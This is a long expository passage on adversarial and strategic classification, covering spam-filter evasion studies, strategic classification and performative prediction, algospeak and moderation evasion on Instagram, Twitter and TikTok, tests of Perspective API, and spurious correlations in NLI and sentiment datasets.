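Checking every possible original would take too long, so in their experiments Dalvi and colleagues counted only originals that differed from the received text in one feature. They found that this worked well.

By the same reasoning, the filter should stop blocking the plain message if every spammer pads it, because only the 4 legitimate messages would still have the plain wording. Padding can therefore reduce the number of legitimate messages that the filter blocks.

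### The spam experiments

Dalvi and colleagues used two small collections. Ling-Spam has 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages, and Email-Data has 642 legitimate and 789 spam messages. They divided each into ten parts for cross-validation and simulated three kinds of spammer. The first could add up to 20 words. The second could add words totaling up to 200 characters. The third could replace up to 20 words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database.

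These are the results for Ling-Spam when blocking a legitimate message cost 10:

| Spammer's changes | Spam missed by naive Bayes | Spam missed by the new filter | Legitimate mail blocked by naive Bayes | Legitimate mail blocked by the new filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | – | 2 | – |
| Added words | 481 | 93 | 2 | 0 |
| Added characters | 477 | 94 | 2 | 0 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 | 2 | 1 |

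Adding words got every spam message past naive Bayes. The new filter missed 93 of them, about as many as naive Bayes had missed before the attack. Substituting synonyms got fewer spam messages past naive Bayes, but the new filter also recovered less of the lost accuracy. When blocking a legitimate message carried a penalty of 1,000, the new filter missed 229 of the spam messages with synonyms and blocked no legitimate mail.

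These results come from ideal conditions. The simulated spammers followed exactly the strategy the filter was designed to expect, and the operator had training data that no spammer had altered and knew the penalty each change carried for the spammer.

### A spammer who learns about the adjustment

Lowd and Meek objected to the assumptions that the spammer knew the original filter completely, had an optimal strategy, and did not know how the operator had adjusted the filter. Dalvi and colleagues had conceded that the two sides were unlikely to know each other's costs, but thought each could make a rough guess.

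It matters more that the spammer doesn't know about the adjustment. In the example, the new filter delivers the plain message because a spammer is expected to pad it. A spammer who found this out could stop padding, and the original advertisement would get through. The calculation protects the operator against one response, and it can make the filter worse against a spammer who responds differently or not at all.

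Dalvi and colleagues partly dealt with this by repeating the game on Ling-Spam. After each round, the simulated spammer fitted a new naive Bayes model to the current filter's verdicts and chose good words from it. The operator then adjusted the filter again. The adjusted filter did better than ordinary naive Bayes in every round. However, the game never settled, and the filter's average utility alternated between two values.

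The spammer's use of good words caused this cycle. Overuse made the words ineffective, so the spammer dropped them in the next round. They then became typical of legitimate mail again, and the spammer went back to them.

### How much a spammer can learn from verdicts

A real spammer has to discover the filter's weaknesses. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many test messages this would take. In their formal version, the spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and can submit others to see the verdicts. The cost of a message x is its weighted distance from the ideal advertisement x*:

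a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢ*|

Here aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i, which would be large for a feature such as the product's name. The spammer wants the lowest-cost message that the filter accepts and doesn't need to learn all the weights. Lowd and Meek call a type of classifier learnable in this sense if the number of tests needed to find this message grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

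For filters that add up word weights and record only whether each word is present, a spammer can provably find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of word changes. The proof assumes that all words are equally hard to change. Learning the whole filter is much harder. Even deciding whether a given word can ever affect a verdict is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

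Lowd and Meek then ran 1,000 trials against each of their Hotmail filters, with 23,000 dictionary words available to the spammer. The median disguise changed 23 words for naive Bayes and 10 for maximum entropy. More than half of the disguises changed no more than 17 per cent more words than the minimum needed, and none exceeded the minimum by more than 50 per cent. But finding a disguise took a median of 261,000 tests for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maximum entropy. With only the 1,000 most common words, the median number of tests fell to 25,000 and 10,000. These figures exclude the 16.3 per cent of naive Bayes trials and 27.6 per cent of maximum entropy trials in which the search failed at the start.

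Keeping the filter secret therefore made an attack harder but did not prevent it. Lowd and Meek left open whether what a spammer learned would still be useful after the operator retrained the filter.

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, proved more generally that if an operator can efficiently learn a classifier from labelled messages, an adversary can efficiently learn a close copy from its verdicts. The adversary treats the verdicts as labels and uses the same learning method. Copying is in one respect easier than the operator's task, because some classifier of the right type is certain to fit the verdicts perfectly.

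### Choosing between two filters at random

An operator can make copying harder by training two filters and choosing one at random for each message. Suppose the operator uses the first filter with probability p and the two filters disagree on a fraction Δ of messages. Vorobeychik and Li showed that the adversary's best copy will then be wrong on a fraction

Δ × min(p, 1 − p)

of the verdicts. This is largest when p is one half. If the filters disagree on 10 per cent of messages, the best copy is wrong on 5 per cent of verdicts.

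Whether this helps depends on the attack. In a targeted attack, the adversary crafts a single message to get past one of the two filters. It always succeeds if the operator uses that filter, and succeeds with probability 1 − Δ if the operator uses the other. The operator's best strategy is to use each filter half the time, which lowers the adversary's success rate from 100 per cent to 1 − Δ/2, still 95 per cent in the example.

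Randomising between filters helps even less when the filters are accurate, because two filters that are nearly always right rarely disagree. If each is wrong on 2 per cent of messages, they disagree on at most 4 per cent, and a targeted attack succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time. When Vorobeychik and Li trained filters on the Enron email collection, randomising between two that used different features made copying less accurate, but the benefit likewise faded as the operator trained both on more data.

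Against indiscriminate attacks, which include most spam, the best policy in their models was usually to use the more accurate filter every time. This supports Lowd and Meek's doubts about filters that give inconsistent answers, at least for bulk mail.

### When legitimate users also adapt

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that only spammers change their behaviour. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) considers cases in which anyone might. In their example, a school notices that pupils from homes with many books do better. If the school uses the number of books to decide whom to admit, parents can buy books that nobody reads.

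"Strategic Classification" describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant sees it and can change its own features, at a cost, before being classified. Contestant gets 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so turning a rejection into an acceptance is worthwhile at any cost below 2. Jury wants to classify Contestant correctly based on the original features. Both players can do well when a good applicant is accepted, whereas earlier models often assumed that one player's gain was the other's loss.

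For some costs, the solution is to raise the threshold. Suppose the school wants to admit children from homes with at least 50 books, and each extra book costs a family 0.05. The school should require 89 books. A family with 50 will buy the missing 39 for 1.95, while a family with 49 would have to pay 2.00 for 40 and won't. The school admits the right children, but a family that already met the intended standard has to buy 39 useless books. *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (2025) notes that earlier research has described this kind of burden on the people a classifier judges.

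Hardt and colleagues proved that Jury can efficiently learn a nearly optimal classifier when costs are "separable", meaning that the cost of a change depends on the difference between one value assigned to the new state and another assigned to the old. For general costs, even closely approximating the best classifier is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that no fast method can always find even a local optimum, one that small adjustments can't improve, unless the problem classes P and PLS are the same, which researchers believe they are not.

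Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They used 15 features, such as the numbers of words, web links and phone numbers. Their model penalized spammers ten times as much for removing a link or phone number as for writing a longer review, because the review might then lose its purpose.

Hardt and colleagues compared their classifier with a linear support vector machine, a standard method that also adds up feature weights. Theirs was more accurate, even with only a small amount of gaming and even when they deliberately gave it the wrong costs. A hybrid of the two often gave a better balance between accuracy and resistance to gaming. They called their cost values "rather arbitrary", and they simulated the gaming by shifting feature values, so they did not test the classifier on reviews that spammers had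 rewritten.

### Where repeated retraining leads

An operator who keeps retraining doesn't have to model anyone's costs. *Performative Prediction* asks whether this process ever ends. As in the first section, θ stands for the classifier's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data it receives in use. A classifier θ* is at a stable point if

θ* = the θ that minimises the average loss on data from D(θ*)

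where the loss measures how bad the predictions are. The classifier is already the best one for the data that its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

The good word from the first section shows how retraining can reach such a point. It began in 10 per cent of legitimate mail and 1 per cent of spam, with a weight of 2.30 towards "legitimate". Suppose spammers respond by adding it to a further 3 per cent of spam for each unit of weight. The word is then in 7.9 per cent of spam, and retraining lowers its weight to 0.23. Most of these spammers drop it, and the next retraining raises the weight to 1.77. The next two retrainings give weights of 0.46 and 1.43, and the swings shrink until the weight settles at about 0.95, with the word in 3.9 per cent of spam.

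If spammers instead add the word to 10 per cent of spam for each unit of weight, the process never settles. They put it in 24 per cent of spam, and retraining makes it a spam cue with a weight of 0.88. They all stop adding it, its weight returns to 2.30 towards "legitimate", and the cycle repeats. Dalvi and colleagues observed the same kind of oscillation.

The general condition for reaching a stable point is

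ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit. The loss must curve upwards everywhere by at least γ, and β limits how quickly its slope can change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its starting value. When the condition fails, retraining can alternate between models forever.

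This framework also covers strategic classification. According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), the main difference is that performative prediction assumes people's responses change smoothly with the classifier, while the other models start from what people want and what changes cost them. A single spammer's response isn't smooth, because they either leave a message alone or add enough words to get it through. The combined response of many spammers with different messages and costs is probably smoother.

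A classifier at a stable point suits the mail it receives, but a different classifier might have led spammers to send mail that was easier to recognise, so the stable classifier isn't necessarily the best one. *Performative Prediction* proves that the two are close together when the loss function is strongly convex and the data change only slightly in response to the classifier.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can also settle when the data respond strongly. In the basic model, the average outcome for a text is αf* + βf. Here f* is a stable signal that doesn't depend on the classifier, f is the classifier's current prediction, and β now measures how strongly that prediction affects the outcome. If the operator adds a penalty δ on large predictions, each retraining gives

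new f = (αf* + βf) / (1 + δ)

and the process converges whenever |β| is less than 1 + δ. Spammers' adoption of good words would make β negative, since predicting that a text is legitimate attracts spam to it. If α is 1 and β is −3, retraining without a penalty makes the swings three times larger each round. With a penalty of 5, they halve each round, and the predictions settle at one ninth of f*. They are much smaller than the stable signal but still rank texts in the right order.

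In spam, the stable signal might come from words that a seller can't give up, such as those describing the product. An operator can't learn from the theorem how strong that signal is. The theorem also assumes that using the classifier won't lead to kinds of text that never occurred before, and spammers break that assumption when they invent new spellings.

### Tests on text, and changes that are improvements

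Recent tests still simulate the spammer. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) includes a spam experiment in which only spammers adapt and the "messages" are random numbers. *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025) uses four public email collections, including Ling-Spam. It extends a model from *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024), in which the adversary sees the finished classifier before responding. If several responses are equally good for the adversary, the operator prepares for the most harmful one.

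The 2024 model avoids Dalvi and colleagues' assumption that the spammer doesn't know about the adjustment. But it treats the adversary's data as continuous, so its adversary can make changes that may be impossible to make by editing a message. Neither approach can replace a test in which people rewrite messages after seeing a filter's verdicts.

Most of these models also assume that a change in wording never changes the correct label. This is reasonable when a spammer adds good words to the bottom of an advertisement, but less so when someone removes an insult from a comment because a toxicity filter flagged it. The edited comment may no longer be abusive, in which case a filter designed to treat such edits as disguise would be wrong to block it.

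A classifier's designer can account for gaming by rewarding changes that people should make anyway. *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* cites work by Kleinberg and Raghavan (2020) on steering people who game a classifier towards useful effort. Its own model of moderation weighs the social harm of distorted content against the loss of free speech instead of maximising accuracy, because user posts have no agreed correct labels.

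## 2012–2023: social media users replace moderated words

Social media users often replace words they believe a platform moderates with coded words, a practice also known as algospeak, from "algorithm" and "speak". A spam message only has to make sense to its recipient, but members of an online community also need to find one another's posts, so they need coded words that other members will recognise. Extremists use coded words to spread hatred, but sex educators and news organisations use them too, often without knowing whether the platform restricts the original word.

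### Instagram's restricted tags

In 2012 Instagram restricted several hashtags that promoted eating disorders. People could still post the banned tags, but searches no longer returned them. Other tags remained searchable, with a warning about graphic content and links to sources of help.

Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology published a study of the effects of Instagram's tag bans in 2016, using 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help*, people mostly stopped using the banned tags and switched to almost identical ones. The researchers found 672 variant spellings of 17 moderated tags, about 40 for each. Posts with the variants received 15 to 30 per cent more likes and comments than posts with the originals.

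A list of banned tags is a very simple classifier that flags every listed spelling and no others. Graham had expected respellings to become strong spam cues once his filter retrained, but a fixed list doesn't update itself, so someone at Instagram had to notice and add each new variant.

Georgia Tech presented the findings as evidence that the ban had made matters worse. The engagement figures only weakly support this, because Instagram had hidden the original tags from searches and the people who used variants may already have had more followers. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing Online Community Practices with Orthographic Variation*, later analysed much the same posts, controlling for each post's author and number of tags. With these controls, the presence of a variant made no significant difference to likes or comments. Posts with spellings further from the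 original got slightly more likes, but no more comments.

The posts with variant tags also mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider community. The ban might have driven people towards more extreme material, or the people already most committed to such material might have been the most likely to respell the tags. Chancellor proposed leaving the tags searchable but showing links to help organisations, or suggesting recovery-related terms in the search box.

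### Did the ban cause the respelling?

People also respell words online to be funny or to show that they belong to a group, so the variants might have spread without a ban. To check this, Stewart and colleagues looked at Twitter, which had not restricted the tags. In a sample of 4,043 tweets from January 2012 to June 2014 that used the tags or their variants, 15.0 per cent contained a variant, compared with 51.9 per cent of the Instagram posts. After the ban, the share rose by 13.1 percentage points on Instagram but did not change significantly on Twitter.

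This is good evidence that the ban led to the respelling, although the Twitter sample was small and covered only three months before the ban. The two services also had somewhat different users.

The ban explains only part of what happened next. Stewart and colleagues measured each variant's edit distance, the smallest number of characters one must add, remove or replace to turn one spelling into another. "Colour" is one edit from "color", and "kolour" is two. In their model, the odds that a post contained a variant four edits from the original rose about eightfold a year, while the odds for variants one edit away fell slightly. On Twitter, only 23 of the 608 tweets with a variant had one that was more than one edit from the original.

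Newcomers drove this change. They used the spellings furthest from the standard in their early weeks and returned to more standard ones as they stayed. Later newcomers used spellings even further from the standard. People who would stay in the community for at least ten weeks were also slightly more likely to use variants than those who soon left.

Stewart and colleagues offered three explanations. Newcomers might have used extreme spellings to prove that they belonged, or to claim a tag as their own. Some apparent newcomers might also have been banned users with new accounts who were trying harder to avoid another ban. The growing distance would be a direct response to moderation only if the last explanation were right, and the researchers could not tell from the data which one was.

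VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025) examined comments under a TikTok video with 70 million views. Far-right users wrote in codes that both helped them evade moderation and showed who belonged to the group. A large community can't easily teach its members a code while keeping it secret from the platform. Some users explained the codes to others in the comments, where moderators could presumably read the explanations too.

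### Operation Google

In September 2016 Google announced that it was developing machine-learning software to detect abusive comments. On 22 September, a thread on /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan, called on users to sabotage this and similar efforts at Twitter by replacing racial slurs with the names of technology companies and their products. The campaign was called Operation Google. Google did not open its classifier, Perspective, to the public until early 2017, so the users could not see how it scored comments when they chose their replacements.

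*Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016) found that "google" appeared on /pol/ at more than five times its normal rate on the first day. The surge was over by 26 September, though the word remained somewhat more common than before. Use of the slurs didn't noticeably change, so the forum's users added the code to their vocabulary without dropping the old words.

The campaign had much less effect on Twitter than the press coverage suggested. On its busiest day there, its most popular hashtag appeared in 5 of the 3 million tweets in a 1 per cent sample, which implies perhaps 500 tweets across the whole site. This count excluded tweets that used the code without a campaign hashtag. Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017), in *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, searched for the coded words instead and found that their use peaked around 4 October, more than a week after the surge on /pol/ had ended.

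The organisers said they wanted to poison the classifier, but the coded posts could do that only if they entered its training data. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) describes these data as millions of comments from publishers, rated by panels of ten people. If the raters had recognised the code often enough, Perspective might have learned to treat a company's name as a sign of abuse and begun to flag harmless comments about the company. But the names were already so common in ordinary writing that a few coded uses would have made little difference. Nelson and colleagues' attack on SpamBayes had the same limitation with common words.

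### Trying to detect the code

Magu and colleagues tried to distinguish coded uses from ordinary ones by looking at the other words in a tweet. They labelled 1,999 tweets containing the coded words, 1,048 of them hateful, and trained a linear classifier on the labelled tweets. In cross-validation it classified 79.4 per cent of tweets correctly. It detected 83 per cent of the hateful tweets but also flagged 25 per cent of the harmless ones.

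Those error rates would matter more in ordinary use, because most people who type a company's name mean the company. If 50 of every 1,000 tweets containing a coded word were hateful, the classifier would catch about 42 of them and wrongly flag about 236 of the other 950. Only 15 per cent of the flagged tweets would be hateful.

One of the classifier's cues was a campaign hashtag from that autumn's US presidential election, which correlated with the hateful label more strongly than any other term. A political slogan does not make a tweet hateful, so the correlation was spurious and could weaken after the election or if the slogan's users changed. Some tweets used the code to warn racists that others understood it. Magu and colleagues labelled these tweets as harmless, although they contained the same coded words as the abuse.

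The method could be used only for known coded words, and the researchers left finding new ones to future work. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) describes one way to find them. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers based on the words that appear around it, and looks for words whose vectors are similar to those of known toxic words. This should work best for new or rare words. A company's name, for example, has so many ordinary uses that a few coded ones would probably barely change its vector.

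### What the early toxicity classifiers had learned

Perspective's main score estimated how likely readers were to find a comment toxic, meaning rude or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. In February 2017, Hosseini and colleagues tested Perspective on nine abusive phrases from the examples on its website. The phrases originally scored between 79 and 91 per cent. Small spelling changes to the abusive words reduced the scores to between 2 and 20 per cent, although a person could still read the insults. When the researchers negated the phrases, so that they no longer insulted anyone, the scores stayed between 65 and 84 per cent.

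Nine phrases are too few to estimate an error rate for comments in general, but both results suggest that Perspective relied heavily on individual words. Hosseini and colleagues considered adding altered spellings to the training data but thought covering every variant of every word was impractical. A spelling checker could undo many of the changes but might cause more false alarms.

A larger study found that such classifiers could fail even when nobody was trying to fool them. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) retested seven published hate-speech models. They measured the six two-class models by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. These models scored between 0.70 and 0.86 on test data from the same collection as their training data, but between 0.11 and 0.51 on other collections of tweets or Wikipedia comments.

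Gröndahl and colleagues found that different kinds of model performed about equally well when trained on the same collection. The choice of model therefore mattered less than the training data and how people had labelled it. Each collection covered somewhat different kinds of abuse, so cues learned from one were often of little use in another.

The models also misclassified swearing as hate speech. Four of the five that the researchers tested on offensive but non-hateful tweets labelled most of them as hate speech. The fifth labelled 89 per cent correctly, but only because its vocabulary lacked more than 40 per cent of the words in an average tweet and it had learned to associate unknown words with harmless text. Perspective similarly gave a friendly three-word sentence a toxicity score of 0.03 without a swear word and 0.82 with one.

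Gröndahl and colleagues then altered hateful posts automatically while keeping them readable. One method, which spammers had used earlier, was to add harmless words. Models that read text as sequences of characters resisted the changes better than models that read whole words, because a respelt word still shares most of its characters with the original. The strongest combination of changes defeated every word-based model and also seriously weakened the character-based models and Perspective. Training on altered posts helped only partly.

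Perspective's developers later moved in this direction with a multilingual model that reads units of text smaller than words, described in *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022). The model outperformed strong alternatives in tests that included disguised spellings, covert toxicity and distribution shift. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026), which focuses on negated insults, nevertheless reports that Perspective had not significantly improved since Hosseini and colleagues' tests. Perspective may have become better at reading altered spellings while still misunderstanding negation.

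Reading characters helps less when a coded term is an ordinary word spelled normally. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) made 7,665 sentences by putting coded terms, slurs and ordinary group names into 237 hateful templates. On average, Perspective rated the sentences with coded terms as less toxic than those with slurs or group names. It also rated sentences with slurs as less toxic than those with ordinary group names, perhaps because it didn't identify some of the slurs as references to people.

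Many researchers relied on Perspective despite these weaknesses. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) found 241 papers about it or using it, including 50 that used it to study online discussion and 29 that used it to remove toxic text from language models' training data. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, says in *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the service will close on 31 December 2026 because AI has advanced and demand for a separate toxicity tool has fallen. *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, advises Perspective users to switch to general language models, which can use the rest of a sentence to interpret a coded word.

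### Harmless speakers on TikTok

Many people who use coded words on TikTok are trying to protect videos on harmless subjects, not to get abusive posts past a classifier. *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (Klug, Steen and Yurechko, 2023) found that creators used them to avoid penalties they considered unjust. The 19 creators interviewed in June and July 2022 had all used at least one coded word, so the interviews can explain why people do it but not how common it is.

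The creators worked out TikTok's supposed rules by trial and error, reading its published guidelines and watching others. They complained that moderation ignored context. One creator who made educational videos about sexual assault said TikTok had removed a video as harassment because it contained the word "harassment". A similar video with the word partly disguised stayed up. Others described removals that seemed random, or thought TikTok was biased against gay or Black creators.

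Most of these users began by replacing single words in captions and on-screen text. When they thought TikTok had begun detecting the replacements, some turned to emojis, gestures or whispering. Some also added captions saying that a video contained no nudity so that the classifier would not flag it, much as spammers had added words common in legitimate email.

A viewer who doesn't know a coded word may miss the point of a video. Klug and colleagues found that coded words often got in the way of making good content. *Euphemisms and alternative spellings of sex and drugs* describes how staff at Deutsche Welle, a German broadcaster that works in 32 languages, began to put symbols and numbers in sensitive words after TikTok flagged some of its videos on drug policy and extremism. They avoid euphemisms because these may be familiar only to speakers of one language or members of one group.

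### Reacting to rules that may not exist

Some of the creators' fears had a basis. Kendra Calhoun, an anthropologist interviewed in *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (Yates, 2024), has written with a colleague that TikTok sometimes deletes or suppresses posts about contentious subjects. But creators usually can't tell which word caused a problem, or whether any word did. *The words you can't say on the internet* (The Star, 2025) points out that a post may fail because of moderation or because it is a bad video.

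This uncertainty can make a useless substitution look effective. One of the interviewed creators estimated that coded words worked 90 per cent of the time. If TikTok restricted one video in ten at random, a creator who changed a word after each restriction would see the next video get through nine times out of ten, and might well credit the change. Creators who never used the plain word again would not find out that it was safe.

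Lowd and Meek's spammers could test their disguised messages against the filter, so their disguises depended on its actual weights. People who avoid a word because of a rumour don't test it, so they may keep avoiding it even if its weight changes.

Mistaken beliefs could even create the rule that people feared. Suppose a word appears in 2 per cent of harmful posts and 1 per cent of harmless ones, which gives it a log-odds weight of 0.69 towards "harmful". A rumour then persuades 80 per cent of its harmless users to switch to a coded word, but only 20 per cent of its harmful users. This changes both words:

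| | Share of harmful posts | Share of harmless posts | Weight towards "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain word before the rumour | 2% | 1% | 0.69 |
| Plain word after the rumour | 1.6% | 0.2% | 2.08 |
| Coded word after the rumour | 0.4% | 0.8% | −0.69 |

A classifier retrained on these posts would weight the plain word much more heavily as a sign of harm. It would then block more posts from harmless people who kept using the word, which would seem to confirm the rumour. It would also treat the coded word as a sign of a harmless post, which would help the harmful users who had adopted it. The figures are invented, and a classifier that used the context of the whole post would be less affected. Publishing the actual rules might stop such a rumour earlier, if people believed them.

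### "Unalive" in 2026

"Unalive", a substitute for words about death and killing, has spread well beyond the platforms where people first used it. In *We are going to kill "unalive"* (October 2026), the technology writer Anil Dash reported hearing people use it in conversation to describe a suicide. *Dodging the algorithm*, an opinion piece in the student newspaper The DePaulia, also describes the word as part of everyday speech, and adds that many users have censored themselves more carefully since TikTok's US operation changed owners in January 2026. Both are commentary and give no counts of how often people use the word.

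Dash writes that people may be avoiding words that platforms punish, or only words they think platforms punish, and that few are willing to find out. Some also choose softer words because a subject is painful. Once people use "unalive" in conversation out of habit, moderation is no longer needed to keep the word in use, so relaxing a platform's rules may not bring the old words back.

Dash wants people to return to plain language, partly because coded words get past filters that users have chosen for themselves. Someone who filters out posts about death or sexual assault may still see them, because the writers have replaced the words that the filter matches.

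## 2018–2022: which word–label correlations can be trusted

Good words fooled spam filters because their link with legitimate mail was a spurious correlation. From 2018, researchers found similar correlations in data that nobody had tried to manipulate, including the datasets they used to test how well programs understand language. They then disagreed about which correlations were spurious and whether anyone could remove them.

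### Cues that annotators left behind

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) examines two large collections, SNLI and MultiNLI. Both test whether a program can decide how two sentences are related, a task called natural language inference. The second sentence, the hypothesis, may follow from the first, contradict it, or be neutral (it might or might not be true). To build the collections, researchers showed paid workers a first sentence and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

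The label describes a relation between two sentences, so a classifier should not be able to predict it from the hypothesis alone. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on only the hypotheses, and it correctly labelled 67 per cent of the SNLI test examples and about 53 per cent of those in MultiNLI. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35 per cent.

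The classifier succeeded because the workers had taken shortcuts. An easy way to contradict a sentence is to negate it, so "nobody" and "never" became cues for contradiction. To write a hypothesis that followed from the first sentence, workers often made that sentence vaguer, so "animal" and "outdoors" became cues for entailment. "Cat" was another cue for contradiction, probably because so many of the original sentences described photographs of dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their example turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors". Gururangan and colleagues call such cues annotation artefacts.

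More complex models, which read both sentences, also did much better on examples where the artefacts helped. The best of the three models scored 93.4 per cent on the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 72.7 per cent on the rest. Some of that gap may be legitimate, because a model should learn facts such as that a dog is an animal.

### Topic and sampling

Spurious correlations also arise when annotators label texts they did not write. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a logistic regression classifier on sentences from film reviews. The name "Spielberg" received a positive weight because many of Steven Spielberg's films had good reviews. "Seagal", the name of a martial-arts actor, received a more negative weight than "failure".

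If Spielberg makes a bad film, the classifier may label its negative reviews as positive. An ordinary test won't reveal this, because his name predicts the label just as well in test sentences from the same reviews. Wang and Culotta therefore measured accuracy separately on sentences where a spurious cue pointed to the wrong label, such as negative sentences that mentioned Spielberg.

Toxicity data have the same problem with identity terms, the words for ethnic, religious and other groups. People often abuse members of these groups online, so the terms correlate with the toxic label although they are not toxic themselves. A classifier that relies on them may flag harmless comments in which people mention their own background.

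The way researchers choose texts can create a correlation that did not exist before. Suppose that 10,000 of 100,000 comments are abusive and that a group's name appears in 2 per cent of both the abusive and the harmless ones, so the name is not correlated with abuse. A researcher who wants many examples of abuse against this group keeps all 200 abusive comments that name it, but only a tenth of everything else. The collection then has 200 abusive and 180 harmless comments with the name, so 53 per cent of the comments that name the group are abusive, compared with 12 per cent of the whole collection.

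Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, distinguish three sources of spurious correlations between words and labels. The label can produce the word, as when a worker who has to write a contradiction uses "nobody". A common cause can produce both, as when a director affects a film's quality and is also named in the review. Or the selection of texts can favour certain combinations of word and label.

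Wang and Culotta tried to separate spurious words from genuine ones automatically. For each word, they looked for sentences with a similar context but a different word in its place. "Refreshing" and "rare" occurred in nearly identical sentences with opposite labels, which suggests that the choice between them affects the label, while sentences with "Spielberg" and "Kevin" had the same label. After training on 200 to 300 words sorted by hand, the method ranked a spurious word above a genuine one between 66 and 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

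### Should any single word predict the label?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, took a stricter view, under which even "amazing" is a spurious cue for a positive film review. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence and would not judge a review by that word alone. Gardner and colleagues therefore argue that in a language-understanding task, no single word should carry any information about the label. For every word xᵢ and every label y,

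P(y | xᵢ) = 1 / (number of labels)

They accept that a developer who only wants accurate labels can usefully rely on the word "amazing". Their condition applies to data that researchers use to teach or test understanding, so it doesn't imply that a spam filter should ignore word frequencies.

To show how human habits break the condition, they model data collection as biased sampling. A person starts with examples in which a word is equally common under two labels. Whenever the word appears with the negative label, the person rejects the example with probability r and draws another. For every 50 positive examples with the word that remain, there are 50 × (1 − r) negative ones, so

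P(positive | word) = 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.1, the probability is 0.526. Collecting more examples in the same way doesn't bring it back to 0.5. It only makes the bias easier to detect. If the word occurs n times and a fraction p of those examples are positive, the usual test statistic is

z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

The bias is statistically significant when p is greater than 0.5 + z\*/(2√n), where z\* is the value that z must exceed. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words from SNLI and set a strict threshold, equivalent to a z\* of about 5, to avoid chance findings. At that threshold, with two labels, a word that occurs 100 times would need a positive label in 75 per cent of its examples, a word that occurs 1,000 times in 58 per cent, and a word that occurs 10,000 times in 52.5 per cent. The word with an r of 0.1 would pass only at 10,000 occurrences.

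Larger datasets therefore expose more artefacts even if people's habits stay the same. Far fewer words passed the test in a sample of about a quarter of SNLI than in the full dataset. There, "for" and "to" had the strongest evidence of a link to the neutral label. Both were only slightly more common in neutral examples, so earlier researchers, who ranked words by strength of correlation, had missed them.

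A model might ignore such small differences. To test this, Gardner and colleagues gave trained models inputs that contained only one word. For SNLI, the 50 words with the strongest evidence of a link to a label raised that label's predicted probability by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the 50 words with the weakest evidence. For a dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was only 2 points. This fits the theory, but the two tests used different models, and one-word inputs are unlike normal text.

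Using more annotators helps if their habits differ, because their biases then partly cancel out, but not with habits they all share, such as those they pick up from the same instructions.

### Pizza, sushi and counterfactual invariance

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that a correlation alone can't show whether a cue is spurious. His argument uses a toy grammar that generates comments about food in three parts: a dish, a linking verb and a description, as in "the pizza was delicious". Only the last two parts determine whether the comment is positive. The grammar chooses the dish and the sentiment together, with these probabilities:

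| | Positive comment | Negative comment |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α) / 4 | (1 − α) / 4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α) / 4 | (1 + α) / 4 |

Here α measures how strongly the writers prefer pizza. If α is 0.6, 80 per cent of the comments about pizza are positive, so "pizza" predicts the label well. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a comment never changes its sentiment, so the label does not depend on the word.

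Conversely, a word can satisfy Gardner and colleagues' condition even though it affects a comment's sentiment. In the grammar, a positive comment can use either "was delicious" or "wasn't disappointing", and a negative one either "was disappointing" or "wasn't delicious". If writers use the plain and negated forms equally often, "delicious" is as common in negative comments as in positive ones, so it satisfies the condition. Replacing it with "disappointing" would still reverse the sentiment of any comment that contains it.

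Real writers probably use the negated forms less often. If 10 per cent of both positive and negative comments use them, 90 per cent of the comments with "delicious" are positive. "Wasn't" still doesn't predict the label, even though changing it to "was" reverses the meaning. Eisenstein concludes that ordinary language will almost never satisfy the condition for every word, and that nobody can identify the harmful correlations without knowing something about the task.

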